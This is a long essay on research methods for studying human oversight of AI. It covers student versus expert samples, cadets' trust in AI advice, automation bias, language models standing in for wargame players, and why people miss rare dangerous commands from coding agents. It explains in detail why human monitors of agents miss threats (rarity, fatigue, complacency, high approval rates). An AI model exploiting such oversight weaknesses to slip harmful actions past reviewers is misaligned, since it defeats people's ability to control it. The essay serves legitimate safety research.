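The best-known warning against student samples in security research concerns average behavior. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave the same counterterrorism problem to military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. A researcher who used only the students would have underestimated how readily officers act. But those percentages don't show whether new information, such as better intelligence, would have changed the two groups' choices by different amounts.

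Mintz and colleagues also found that the officers were more inclined than the students to settle for an acceptable option rather than look for the best one. This difference is more worrying for experiments, because a participant who stops at the first acceptable option may never consider the information the researcher varied.

Other political scientists think their field exaggerates these gaps. In *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. He concluded that the two groups make decisions more similarly than political scientists assume, and that many of the gaps in their attitudes come from differences in who belongs to each group rather than from expertise. On this view, researchers should compare professionals with members of the public who resemble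 them in traits such as age and education.

### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary adults in their nine-country aircraft experiment by citing research that experts' decisions are little better than the public's. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later tested how far the public resembles the military by giving the same task to cadets at West Point, which trains U.S. Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In May 2025, the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

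The cadets changed their answers after receiving advice less often than the public did, and they followed wrong advice from the AI less than half as often. They also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while the public switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They suggest that West Point's training, which includes AI, may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

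The paper reports the gap between the groups in several ways, and the figures are easy to confuse.

| Result in Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Public | What the figures appear to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, in the summary tables | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
| Switched, in the comparison of advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% | Unclear |
| Followed wrong AI advice, simple count | 3.9% | 9.0% | Rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
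| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |

The higher switching figures are based on 2,072 rounds for the cadets and 6,254 for the public, which is about how many rounds included advice. Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the lower figures are only about half as large. Counting the rounds without advice, when nobody could switch, would not fully explain the gap, since it would lower the higher figures only to about 12% for the cadets and 20% for the public. The lower figures may leave out some kinds of switch, but this is a guess. By either measure, the cadets switched roughly 40% less than the public.

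For wrong advice, the adjusted estimate is the better guide, because the simple count divides the errors by a total that includes rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this mistake.

The study also found algorithm aversion about equally common in both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but these figures are hard to trust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent, which should have left about half as many rounds as they report. Their totals fit all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. If those are the rounds they counted, a respondent who identified the airplane correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer was recorded as rejecting correct advice.

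### Did training make the difference?

The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, who would have scored about 50% by guessing. Practice was untimed and the airplanes were clearly visible, so many members of the public apparently either did not understand the task or did not try very hard.

Skill alone could explain why the cadets switched less, even if both groups judged advice equally well. As in the earlier survey, the adviser disagreed with respondents in about half of the rounds, regardless of their skill. Someone who was right 77% of the time and switched only when wrong would switch in 11.5% of the rounds (0.5 × 0.23). Someone who was right 52% of the time and did the same would switch in 24% (0.5 × 0.48). The cadets actually switched in 14% of the rounds and the other group in 23%. These rates do not show that either group switched at the right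 moments, and both groups were probably less accurate in the timed rounds than in practice.

The results for wrong advice are stronger evidence for the researchers' interpretation. The cadets presumably started with more correct answers, so they had more chances to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, yet they did so less often. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer after wrong AI advice about 11% of the time, and the public about 35%. However, the cadets also had better reason to be confident in their answers, while someone who is guessing has little reason to resist any adviser. The cadets' resistance may therefore reflect knowledge of airplanes more than good judgment about AI.

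Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the difference remained. The adjustment helps, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. A person who can identify 70% of the airplanes would get three or fewer of five right almost half the time.

Their analysis also casts doubt on the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Once it accounted for which group people belonged to, neither their background in AI nor their beliefs about it predicted who followed wrong advice. West Point may teach something useful that the questionnaire did not measure. But the cadets differed from the public in many other ways, including how the academy selected them and how much they cared about identifying military aircraft. The public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this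 gap matters little because the airplane task is the same and most people still know little about AI. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to the extra exposure since 2022.

The cadets' response to the adviser's training is the most interesting result because it concerns how people react to a change rather than their average behavior. The response was statistically significant for cadets but not for the public. That alone doesn't show that the two groups differed, but a direct comparison suggests they did. The effect was 3.6 percentage points larger among cadets, with a standard error of about 1.4 points if each round counts as independent.

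Even so, respondents can react to a description only if they read it, so the public's indifference may be another sign that many were clicking through the survey. The survey set the advisers' accuracy separately, so the trained adviser was right no more often than the other one. Trusting the trained adviser more would be sensible in real life, but doing so gave the cadets no advantage here.

To find out whether training works, researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of the cadets about automation bias before the task and teach the rest afterward. Both halves would then have the same background and take the survey in the same year.

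Cadets are also not yet officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were averse to algorithms, whereas the cadets switched their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. But the cadets were naming airplanes, a very different task from the Israeli personnel's decisions about strikes.

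Researchers can recruit more senior officers, at least for a survey. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions, using a conjoint design, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random. This design can show which features make officers say they would trust a system, but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

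### Students and airline pilots in the simulator

Aviation researchers tested both students and professionals for automation bias long before language models existed. In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

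The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, yet they still missed events when it was silent. The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A company that measured only overall performance might never have noticed that the aid had introduced a new kind of error, missing events when it was silent.

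Inexperience alone does not explain these mistakes, because airline pilots, who unlike undergraduates are in the habit of checking one instrument against another, made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerized aircraft fly simulated flights that gave them similar chances to miss a problem or follow bad guidance. Other experiments found the errors in two-person crews as well as in people working alone. Here the students were a good guide to whether professionals would make this kind of mistake, but not necessarily to how often, because the pilots flew different scenarios.

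The students were a worse guide to how pilots would respond to a possible remedy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding the pilots accountable in an experiment had no significant effect. Professional pilots may already feel responsible for the aircraft, so a researcher's reminder would add little, although a small study could also have missed a modest benefit. A company that tested a warning such as "you are responsible for this command" on students could overestimate its effect on experienced engineers.

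Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This doesn't show that making pilots feel accountable would help, because the finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. When researchers ask professional overseers why they approved something, the answers may likewise describe what normally happens rather than what happened that day.

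Expertise offers limited protection against bad advice in medicine too. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80% to 45% when an AI misled them. Recruiting experts makes a study more relevant, but researchers should not assume that experts will be immune to an effect seen in students.

### Language models as players

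Researchers who find it too hard to recruit a few hundred experts can have a language model play instead, for as many games as they can pay for. Lamparth and colleagues tried this in 2024 with the Taiwan game, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One model played a whole team, rather than a separate model playing each person. It received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and then chose the team's orders. The researchers compared 80 games from each model with the choices of the 48 human teams.

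For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. The same was true for 10 actions with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-4o. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more, so there may still be sizable differences on some of these actions. The more capable models matched people on fewer actions, so researchers can't assume that more capable models are better substitutes for human players.

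GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to let an AI weapon choose targets while a human decided whether to fire. Using these models to predict how much control officials would give such a weapon would have misled a researcher.

The models were especially poor at reproducing differences between people. Changing the simulated players' ages, genders and professional backgrounds had no significant effect on their orders. Lamparth and colleagues then described every player as a "strict pacifist" or every player as an "aggressive sociopath," and still found no significant difference, although real pacifists and sociopaths would presumably disagree about whether to open fire.

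The simulated discussions were also not very realistic. Each player typically spoke once, briefly, and agreed with the others, even when the researchers told the model that players should disagree more. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". When the model wrote longer discussions, its teams chose more actions and tended to be more aggressive, so a researcher's choice of discussion length can change the result.

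These findings describe three models that are now obsolete. Newer models may well have overcome the dull dialogue in particular, and GPT-4's discussions were already better than GPT-3.5's. A 2026 debate experiment by Carro and colleagues compared people with more recent models, though as judges rather than wargame players. Reading debates made people and GPT-5.2 more accurate but made the small model Gemma-3-4B much less accurate. A researcher who used only models would have concluded that debate helps judges or that it harms them, depending on which model they picked.

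Running more simulated games does not solve this problem, because it gives a more precise estimate of what a model does without showing whether people do the same. Lamparth and colleagues also put most of their data and materials online, so a newer model that reproduces their human results could be remembering them. In a fairer test, researchers would record a model's predictions for a new experiment before any people take part, then check whether it had predicted the average result, the effect of each change, and how much people differed from one another. A model that gave every simulated developer the same one-in-seven chance of blocking the dangerous command in Anthropic's study would match the testers' average but would not show whether some testers were much more careful than others.

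Models can still help researchers prepare experiments with human participants. Researchers could have a model play through a draft briefing to find contradictions, or use one to suggest orders missing from the menu. The browser game's designer might have learned from a model playing a skeptical developer that some people keep nothing secret in their shell profiles.

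## How rare danger, low stakes and awareness of a test change behavior

Studies of the same job can disagree for reasons besides the choice of players. Players of scalex.dev's browser game missed about a third of the threats, while the testers in Anthropic's coding study missed 86.4%. Both groups approved or blocked a coding agent's commands, but the studies differed in almost every other way.

| Condition | Browser game | Anthropic's study |
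|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | About 34% of all commands | One per session |
| What people expected | Threats | An evaluation of some kind |
| Other work | None | A coding task |
| Time | About six seconds per decision | No reported countdown |
| After approving a threat | Lost points and a frozen screen | Nothing dangerous happened |
| Reward | A score | Payment |
| People | Volunteers who chose to play | Testers hired through a vendor |
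| Type of danger | 37 threats, some of them disguised | A clearly dangerous command |

Two of these differences should have helped the testers, who were under less time pressure and faced a more obvious danger. The game commands most like theirs are probably the obviously destructive ones, which players missed only 11.7% of the time. The other differences therefore have to account for an even larger gap than the one between the headline figures.

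Neither study can show which differences mattered, because they were all present at once. Researchers could separate their effects by randomly assigning people to frequent or rare threats, with or without a warning and with or without other work. A first step could be to cut the share of threats in the scalex.dev game to 2%. If players made as many decisions as before, they would still face about 8,000 threats.

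### The same skill with a stricter threshold

The testers may have been as good as the players at telling bad commands from harmless ones, but less willing to block. Suppose an overseer in the game blocks 66% of the bad commands and 30% of the harmless ones. The 30% is an assumption. The overseer's sensitivity is then

d′ = z(0.66) − z(0.30) ≈ 0.94

and the response criterion, c, is about 0.06. If d′ stays the same and c rises to about 1.57, the hit rate falls to 13.6%, the same as the testers', and the false-alarm rate falls to about 2%. In principle, then, the whole gap could arise without any loss of discernment.

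The table compares these two imaginary overseers. The last two columns show how often each one's blocks are correct, which depends on the base rate.

| Overseer (d′ = 0.94) | Bad actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are right if 34% of actions are bad | Blocks that are right if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 66% | 30% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Reluctant | 13.6% | 2% | 77% | 0.6% |

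In 100 commands from the game, the suspicious overseer blocks about 22 of the 34 bad ones and 20 of the 66 harmless ones, so 53% of the blocks are right. If only one command in 1,000 is bad, the same overseer blocks about 300 harmless commands and has a two-thirds chance of catching the bad one. Only about 0.2% of the blocks are then right, although the overseer is just as good at telling bad commands from harmless ones.

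Continuing to block commands can be sensible even when 998 of every 1,000 blocks are wrong, though few people would keep doing it. Over 1,000 commands, the suspicious overseer blocks about 280 more harmless commands than the reluctant one and catches, on average, about 0.5 more bad ones. The extra suspicion is worthwhile if letting one bad command through does more harm than about 530 needless interruptions, or nearly nine hours of work at a minute each. Losing a scratch file would do less harm than that, and leaking customers' passwords would do far more.

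Inattention could also explain why the testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they had read about one prompt in five and judged those as the suspicious overseer does, they would have blocked the same share of dangerous commands but about 6% of the harmless ones, compared with 2% if they were reluctant to block. Anthropic's article doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic reports that people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That is closer to the figure for reluctance, but those users are different people, and some of their refusals probably had nothing to do with danger.

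### What happens when targets are rare

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for two decades, mostly with airport security and medical scans in mind. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people searching pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults. Each completed 1,400 searches for a tool, such as a hammer, among gray, blurred pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The d′ and c in the table come from the average hit and false-alarm rates of the group without that key.

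| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Tools missed when people could correct themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

As tools became rarer, people missed three times as many, but their sensitivity hardly changed. They had become more reluctant to answer "yes".

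Most other experiments have had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals favored striking results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the published reports gave too little data.

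This makes reluctance a plausible explanation for the testers' misses. But people in search experiments know what they are looking for and expect to find it sometimes, while the testers had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command. Most of the rare targets in the experiments also appeared in 2% to 5% of searches, which may be much more often than a developer sees a dangerous command at work.

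Fleck and Mitroff also found that participants missed only 10% of the rarest tools when they could correct themselves. Many had evidently seen the tool but pressed "no" out of habit. In Anthropic's study, the vendor recorded only whether the tester approved the command, so a tester who recognized the danger half a second after clicking would still have counted as a miss. A short delay before each command runs, with a button to cancel it, might let some of these testers correct themselves, but it would not help people who had not read the command.

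Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to all rare dangers. Their participants took less than three seconds per search, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also cited a large study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. Later research suggests otherwise, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people who miss more when targets are rare.

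Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, the effect is more like failing to read something than being reluctant to flag it. But wandering attention cannot fully explain Fleck and Mitroff's results. Someone who answered "no" to a quarter of the pictures without looking would raise only about a quarter fewer false alarms, while the false-alarm rate of Fleck and Mitroff's participants fell by more than 90%.

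### Rare kinds of danger

A particular kind of danger can be rare even when danger in general is not, and people often miss the rare kinds. The best evidence comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated luggage for 78 illegal items. Researchers at Duke University analyzed searches of 20 million virtual suitcases, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but found the 30 rarest, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, in only 27%.

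Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, describe the relationship between frequency and detection as logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold fall in frequency lowers accuracy by roughly the same amount. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize, since the game used different objects at different frequencies. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the same object common for some players and rare for others.

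If the pattern holds for coding agents, overseers may become good at catching the mistakes their agent makes every week but remain bad at catching new ones. A test built from familiar mistakes would then overstate how well overseers catch new ones.

### Making danger more common

One possible remedy is to show people threats more often. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, in Scientific American, describes a study in which airport screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Screeners did better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

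Other remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped, a burst of frequent targets during which people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more suspicious rather than better at spotting targets. Slipping fake threats into a developer's day would probably raise false alarms too, and each extra one would delay real work.

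The benefit of bursts is also a problem for researchers, who have to plant many threats to calculate a person's d′. A session full of threats may create the alertness they want to measure. Suppose they want 20 bad commands per person and no more than one in every 100 prompts. Each person then has to answer at least 2,000 prompts, which takes at least 20 working days at 100 prompts a day. Researchers who can't run a study that long have to choose between planting one threat per person, as Anthropic did, and measuring people who are on alert.

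### Learning that nothing ever goes wrong

People can become reluctant to report rare targets because they keep finding out that "no" was the right answer. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every search whether they were right. They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect of rarity in jobs where people seldom get feedback.

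Overseers of coding agents seldom get accurate feedback on their decisions, but they may feel as if they do. A developer approves a command, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the work continues. The same thing could happen if the command had sent a password to a stranger. A developer who takes the lack of visible problems as proof of a good decision may become less suspicious after every approval, even the mistaken ones. The search experiments did not test this because their feedback was normally accurate.

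Overseers may miss more problems in long sessions. People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the "vigilance decrement." They have found it in tasks such as spotting network intrusions and supervising semi-automated trains. In classic vigilance experiments, the signal appears briefly and disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An approval prompt is more like the medical image because it waits for an answer, while watching an agent's output scroll past is more like a vigilance task.

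If the fall in the testers' block rate from about 17% to 5% during a session was real, the testers may have grown tired, or they may have learned that dangerous prompts are rare, since answering 50 harmless ones is good evidence of that. A break after the 50th prompt would help to separate the two explanations, because it should reduce fatigue without changing what the testers had learned.

The testers' false-alarm rate would also help show whether they became more reluctant to block commands or worse at recognizing danger. If their d′ stayed at 0.94 and only their criterion rose, the rate should have fallen from about 3% to 0.5%. If they became worse at recognizing danger, they could have missed more threats without blocking harmless commands any less often.

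### When the automation usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed that having other work to finish, as Anthropic's testers did, can matter a great deal. In two experiments, 40 people used a simplified flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed.

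The system always caught the same share of malfunctions for some people, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent system were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the system's failures very well, and its reliability made no difference.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what appears to be the first of these experiments. It had 24 participants, and 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The highly reliable system caught 14 of them and the less reliable one caught nine. When the system missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to respond. After the fourth block, people whose system varied in reliability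 caught over 80% of its failures, while detection stayed low among those whose system was consistent.

Failures were frequent in this experiment. People with the consistently less reliable system had seven to catch every ten minutes, while people whose system varied had an average of four or five, yet the first group caught a smaller share. Something other than the rarity of failures must therefore contribute to complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of how well a system works and stop revising it if the system never changes.

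For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the automated system off completely. People who had been using the consistent version improved but did not catch up with the others. If overseers of coding agents are similar, an agent suddenly getting worse might not be enough to make them fully attentive again.

Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the two manual tasks because the gauges would be automated, though they also told them to watch for failures. Some of the neglect may therefore have been obedience, but this cannot explain the difference between the groups, since everyone received the same instructions. The researchers found no significant difference between the two consistent systems, but with only about six users per system, they could easily have missed a difference. In a later dissertation, Bailey found that operators trusted a system more as it became more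 reliable, and monitored it less well as their trust increased.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that complacency arises when people have other tasks competing for their attention. That situation fits Anthropic's testers and most working developers far better than it fits someone playing a 60-second game.

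### Points, pay and real losses

People in both studies had little to lose. Overseers might be more careful at work, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and approving it costs a company $50,000. The expected loss is then $5 per prompt. If reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, costs 50 cents of a developer's time and raises the chance of catching a threat by 20 percentage points, it prevents an average loss of $1. That makes careful reading worthwhile at work, whereas in Anthropic's test environment it would not have prevented any real loss.

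However, the developer pays the 50 cents every time and may never notice the dollar saved. A needless block delays work immediately, whereas a missed threat may harm someone else months later. Real work therefore raises the stakes of both mistakes, and the pressure to keep going may be stronger than the fear of a loss.

Experiments on rewards suggest that stakes matter but do not cancel the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offered higher rewards for some targets than others. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that being motivated by the task itself has a similar benefit. The rewards in these experiments were tiny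 compared with the harm from a bomb on an aircraft or a leaked customer database.

Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that U.S. airport screeners failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal government test in 2015. Screeners know that a missed bomb could kill people, so high stakes alone do not guarantee good detection. The figure does not show how much of the failure was due to the rarity of dangerous items, because the test had no comparison in which they were common. The items may also have been unusually hard to find.

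Time pressure also differed between the studies. The browser game's developer argues that the countdown resembles the pressure to ship software quickly. Haste can cause misses. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people responded faster in the searches leading up to a miss than in those leading up to a hit. But haste cannot explain the gap between the studies, because the game's players were the ones in a hurry. Caruso and colleagues found no significant link between time limits and the size of the criterion shift, though they note that tasks with strict limits often use simpler pictures.

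### Knowing that it is a test

A warning like the one the game's players received leads people to expect more threats, so they need less evidence to block a command. By contrast, testers who were certain that nothing in a study could do harm would have had no reason to block any command, however alarming it looked.

A warning does not remove the effect of rarity, though. Before each set of searches, Fleck and Mitroff told participants whether tools would be common or rare. They also urged them to resist falling into an automatic "no" and compared the task to airport security. Participants who had no option to correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. So the players' advantage over the testers probably did not come from the warning alone. The players also met threats every few commands, which kept reminding them what to look for.

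Knowing that researchers were watching may have led some testers to read more carefully than usual and others to approve because they thought a cooperative participant should. Anthropic could have learned more by asking testers afterward whether they had noticed the command and what they thought it would do. Their answers would have been imperfect, but they could have helped distinguish testers who missed the danger from those who noticed it and thought it was fake, which is a different problem.

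People also respond to the rules of the game itself. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) borrows the term "magic circle" for the place and time a game creates, in which the rules give events their meaning. Blocking every command earns a joke title in the browser game but would soon annoy colleagues at work. The game can also make trivial stakes feel important, so a keen player may care more about losing 100 points than a tired developer does about a leak that will probably never happen.

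*Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) describes a related problem in military games, where players want to win, please their superiors or show off their own service's weapons, and these goals may not match what the game's sponsor wants to learn. For example, a sponsor may want to study how commanders calm a conflict, but the rules may reward players for escalating it.

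### Choices about an imagined future

Downes-Martin has a more basic objection to treating players' decisions as forecasts. Players in a wargame must imagine a situation they have never faced, such as a nuclear war, and decide what they would do. According to research he cites on intelligence failures, even introspective people cannot say how they would have acted if they had known something different. If so, officers who sincerely choose restraint in a wargame may act quite differently in a real crisis.

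This applies to the Taiwan game, whose players recommended limits on a weapon they had never used. It applies less to the browser game and to Anthropic's study, which recorded people approving or blocking commands. People may behave differently under other conditions, but these studies observed behavior instead of asking people to predict it. Researchers should therefore trust a record of whether developers noticed a dangerous command more than a survey asking whether they would.

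Downes-Martin recommends that designers study how players interpret information, which options they reject and why. But by his own argument, players may not know what drives their decisions, so the reasons they give may be wrong. His other suggestion, to give players different information and see how their decisions change, is stronger because it does not depend on players understanding themselves. The absence of real fear could still distort the results, as in the Taiwan game.

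### Realistic screens and realistic tasks

Research on rare targets suggests that designers who want more natural behavior should consider how the task works before trying to make the simulation look real. Caruso and colleagues compared studies that used letters, everyday objects, simulated luggage and medical images. They found that how far people's criterion shifted depended on how much rarer the targets became and whether people received feedback after every search. Neither the type of picture nor whether the observers were novices or professionals had a significant effect.

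Appearance may still matter. An earlier, smaller review found a smaller shift with simulated luggage and a larger one with simple shapes, and Caruso and colleagues had too few studies of shapes to settle the point. But looking for a T among Ls produces the same kind of error, even though the task resembles neither airport security nor radiology.

A task can look realistic and still lack what makes the real job difficult. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* notes that visual search appeals to researchers partly because it resembles everyday tasks and so seems to have ecological validity. Real breast-cancer scans alone would not give an experiment that validity. Among 1,000 women screened in North America, three or four are likely to have cancer, so radiologists do a different job in an experiment where half of the scans show a tumor.

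The browser game has the same weakness, even though its log and commands are convincing. Anthropic's study was closer to real work. A researcher could get closer still with a plain text message that interrupts developers during their own projects and shows them a planted threat once a month. The message would look less like Claude Code than the game does, but threats would still be rare, and developers would still have other work to do and feel much of the same boredom.

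## Comparing simulated oversight with oversight at work

Planting threats in developers' own projects would also let researchers test whether simulations predict how well people oversee AI at work. They could put 200 developers through a simulated coding session, count the dangerous commands each one blocks, and then plant similar commands in the same developers' daily work for six months. If those who did well in the simulation also caught more threats at work, employers could use the simulation to choose or train overseers. Psychologists call this kind of test predictive validation, and no published study appears to have done it with people who oversee AI agents.

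Regulation may soon make this gap more important. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses how to check that companies meet the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An examiner could use a checklist to confirm whether staff have been trained and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, the examiner could have staff monitor an AI system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The second method is clearly more informative, but a company that relied on it would still be assuming that people who pass the test also oversee well on ordinary days.

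### Precedents in other jobs

*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* compared the test results of 41 mammogram readers with the change in their annual cancer detection rates around the year they first took the test. Readers who found more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (a correlation of 0.69), while those who correctly cleared more of the healthy cases tended to improve less (−0.53).

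Both correlations could arise if the test measured how readily readers flag an image. A reader who flags images readily (one with a low response criterion) finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and the detection rate counts only the cancers. The study also predicted changes in readers' performance rather than its level, so it doesn't show that the best test-takers found the most cancers at work.

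Airport security has a closer precedent. CASRA (2012), a Swiss center that offers an X-ray test for job applicants, reported that screeners who scored higher on the test found more of the fictional threats planted in their daily work. CASRA had an interest in that result, but comparing test scores with performance at work is the right design.

Matching average scores are weaker evidence that a simulation reproduces the real task. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared virtual and physical versions of a human-robot task. Participants were about equally aware of the situation in both. In the virtual version, those with better awareness also performed better, but in the physical version there was no significant link. The researchers suggest this was because virtual players patrolled and had to predict where problems would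 occur, whereas people in the physical version waited at a central spot and depended on how fast they could reach each room. A researcher who compared only average awareness would have concluded that the simulation was a good copy.

Even a good simulation can look useless if the scores are noisy. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of simulation score × reliability of work score)

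Reliability is how consistently a score ranks the same people when they repeat the test, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true correlation between simulation scores and work scores is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.27. They would need about 105 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 19 if both scores were perfectly reliable. A study like Anthropic's would therefore be a poor starting point, because one planted command per person would give an unreliable score.

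Prediction also requires that people differ from one another in consistent ways, and there is some evidence that they do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, compared with 2% for differences between kinds of work. Some of that 28% may only reflect developers' habits of choosing high or low numbers on every question.

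### What Claude Code's usage records show

Without a validation study, the best evidence about ordinary overseers comes from usage records. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. It takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. The rejections show that users are willing to say no, but a plan covers a whole job, and a developer may reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach. If plans need changes far more often than commands do, someone who reviews both with equal care will reject far more plans.

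The approval rate is also almost unaffected by how many dangerous commands people catch. If b is the base rate of dangerous prompts, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share approved = 1 − [bH + (1 − b)F]

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and overseers refuse 3% of the harmless ones. An overseer who catches every dangerous command approves 96.9% of prompts, and one who catches none approves 97.0%.

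A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate has fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have given them fewer reasons to refuse.

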